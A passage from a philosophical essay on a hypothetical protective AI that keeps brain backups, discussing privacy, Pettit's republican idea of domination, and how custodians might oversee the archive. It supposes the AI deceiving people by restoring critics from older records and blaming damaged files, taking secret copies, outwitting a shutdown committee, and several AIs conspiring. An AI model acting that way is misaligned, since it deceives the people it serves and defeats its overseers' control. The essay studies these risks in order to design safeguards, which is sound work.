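If the AI waits too long to declare a missing climber dead, the family suffers needlessly, but if it acts too soon, it may find the original alive on a ledge. Constant tracking would prevent most of these mistakes, but people could choose slower detection in exchange for more privacy. Someone who checked in only once a month would be dead for about two weeks, on average, before the AI noticed, though they would lose no more memories than if it had noticed at once. Others might wear a device that sent a signal only when their heart stopped, although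 a murderer could tamper with it. Neither arrangement would let the AI repair the original brain, which has to be done within minutes.

The scans are more intrusive than the tracking, because anyone who can read a backup can read everything the person remembers. Police would want to search backups for evidence of crimes, and employers and jealous partners would want to read them too. The AI should forbid them to read a backup without the person's consent, but it would still be able to read the backup itself.

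### Power over everyone in the archive

People might object to the AI's power to misuse records even if it never did so. Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) explains why, using an idea of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. One agent dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will, even if it never does. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them say what they like. The workers have some latitude, but they speak by permission and so are not free. He adds that people can be in this position without knowing it.

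The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with slaves whose master leaves them alone. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, they would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to flatter the master would become freer. Pettit and other republicans find this absurd. They think the slaves need a master with less power, and that a kinder master would not make them free.

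A protective AI would dominate people even without backups, since it could stop them from doing almost anything. Backups would increase its power. It could decline to restore someone who criticised it, or restore them from a record made before they became a critic and blame a damaged file. Death at least put a slave out of the master's reach, but an AI that held a dead person's backup could bring them back under its power.

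Some critics think that domination is only an obscure name for the likelihood of interference. If they are right, an AI that would almost certainly never misuse a backup hardly threatens anyone's freedom. Pettit replies that people with a very kind master still have a master. The AI's defenders could say that its good behaviour comes from goals that its designers built in and published, rather than from a kind mood. Republican theorists disagree about whether that would be enough. Some think power is under control if effective, publicly known rules or goals reliably constrain it, and a well-designed AI might pass that test. Others think the people affected have to control the power themselves, which published goals alone would not let them do.

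It would be hard to give people that control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a superintelligent agent with an independent central bank. Legislators can accept the bank's independence partly because they can change its mandate, and occasionally do. The paper argues that a formal right to overrule a superintelligence would not be enough if people could not use it in practice. A committee with the legal power to shut down the archive would have little real control if the AI could outwit its members, or if a shutdown meant that nobody who died that week would come back.

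### Who should hold the backups?

If people kept their own backups, the AI would scan a climber, hand over the record and delete everything else. But the climber couldn't restore himself, so he would have to leave the record with someone. If his wife held it, she would have a great deal of power over him, especially if he climbed often. Pettit's test for freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and a husband who had to stay on good terms with his wife to be revived would fail it. Homes are also easier to burgle than archives, and a Sysop would have to look for private copies that the AI couldn't see.

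Giving complete copies to several custodians protects people from losing their backups, but each copy could be stolen. A better method is to encrypt the backup and split the key into five pieces, so that unlocking it takes any three. Each custodian would keep one piece and could store the encrypted backup anywhere. The table assumes that each complete copy or key piece has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen each year, that these events are independent, and that encrypted backups are so widely copied that only the key can be lost.

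| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing the backup | Yearly chance that a thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five complete copies | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Five pieces of a key, any three of which work | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 billion |

The numbers are invented, and real custodians might share a weakness that would let a thief rob all five. Splitting the key also doesn't protect the record while the AI is making the scan or restoring the person, because the record has to be readable then. An AI that wanted a secret copy could take one at either point.

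The custodians would therefore have to be able to watch the AI, and human custodians might not notice what it was doing. Other AIs of similar ability might notice, if they had different designs and answered to different people. Having several independent systems would also guard against shared disasters, but Yudkowsky's deck of cards is a reason against it, because each additional AI that can run minds is another chance of an abusive one. The custodians could reduce that danger by giving each AI access to only one piece of the key and letting all of them inspect each other's computers. People would then depend on the AIs not to conspire, which is safer than depending on one AI to behave well, though it is hard to say how much safer.

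Rules would also have to specify who can start a restoration. The AI might need the person's standing consent and evidence of death that several custodians had checked separately. This would prevent most accidental duplicates and make it difficult to run a copy in secret. But if every custodian had to agree, any one of them could keep someone dead by refusing. It would be safer to let three out of five approve a restoration, and to make anyone who objected give reasons to a court within a few days. Someone would need to represent the dead person in court, since they couldn't challenge the delay themselves.

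People who don't trust any of these arrangements could ask for their records to be destroyed. The AI should agree, since compulsory backup would be hard to justify. But nobody can prove that a file has no other copies, so these people would have to trust the AI when it said it had destroyed them all.
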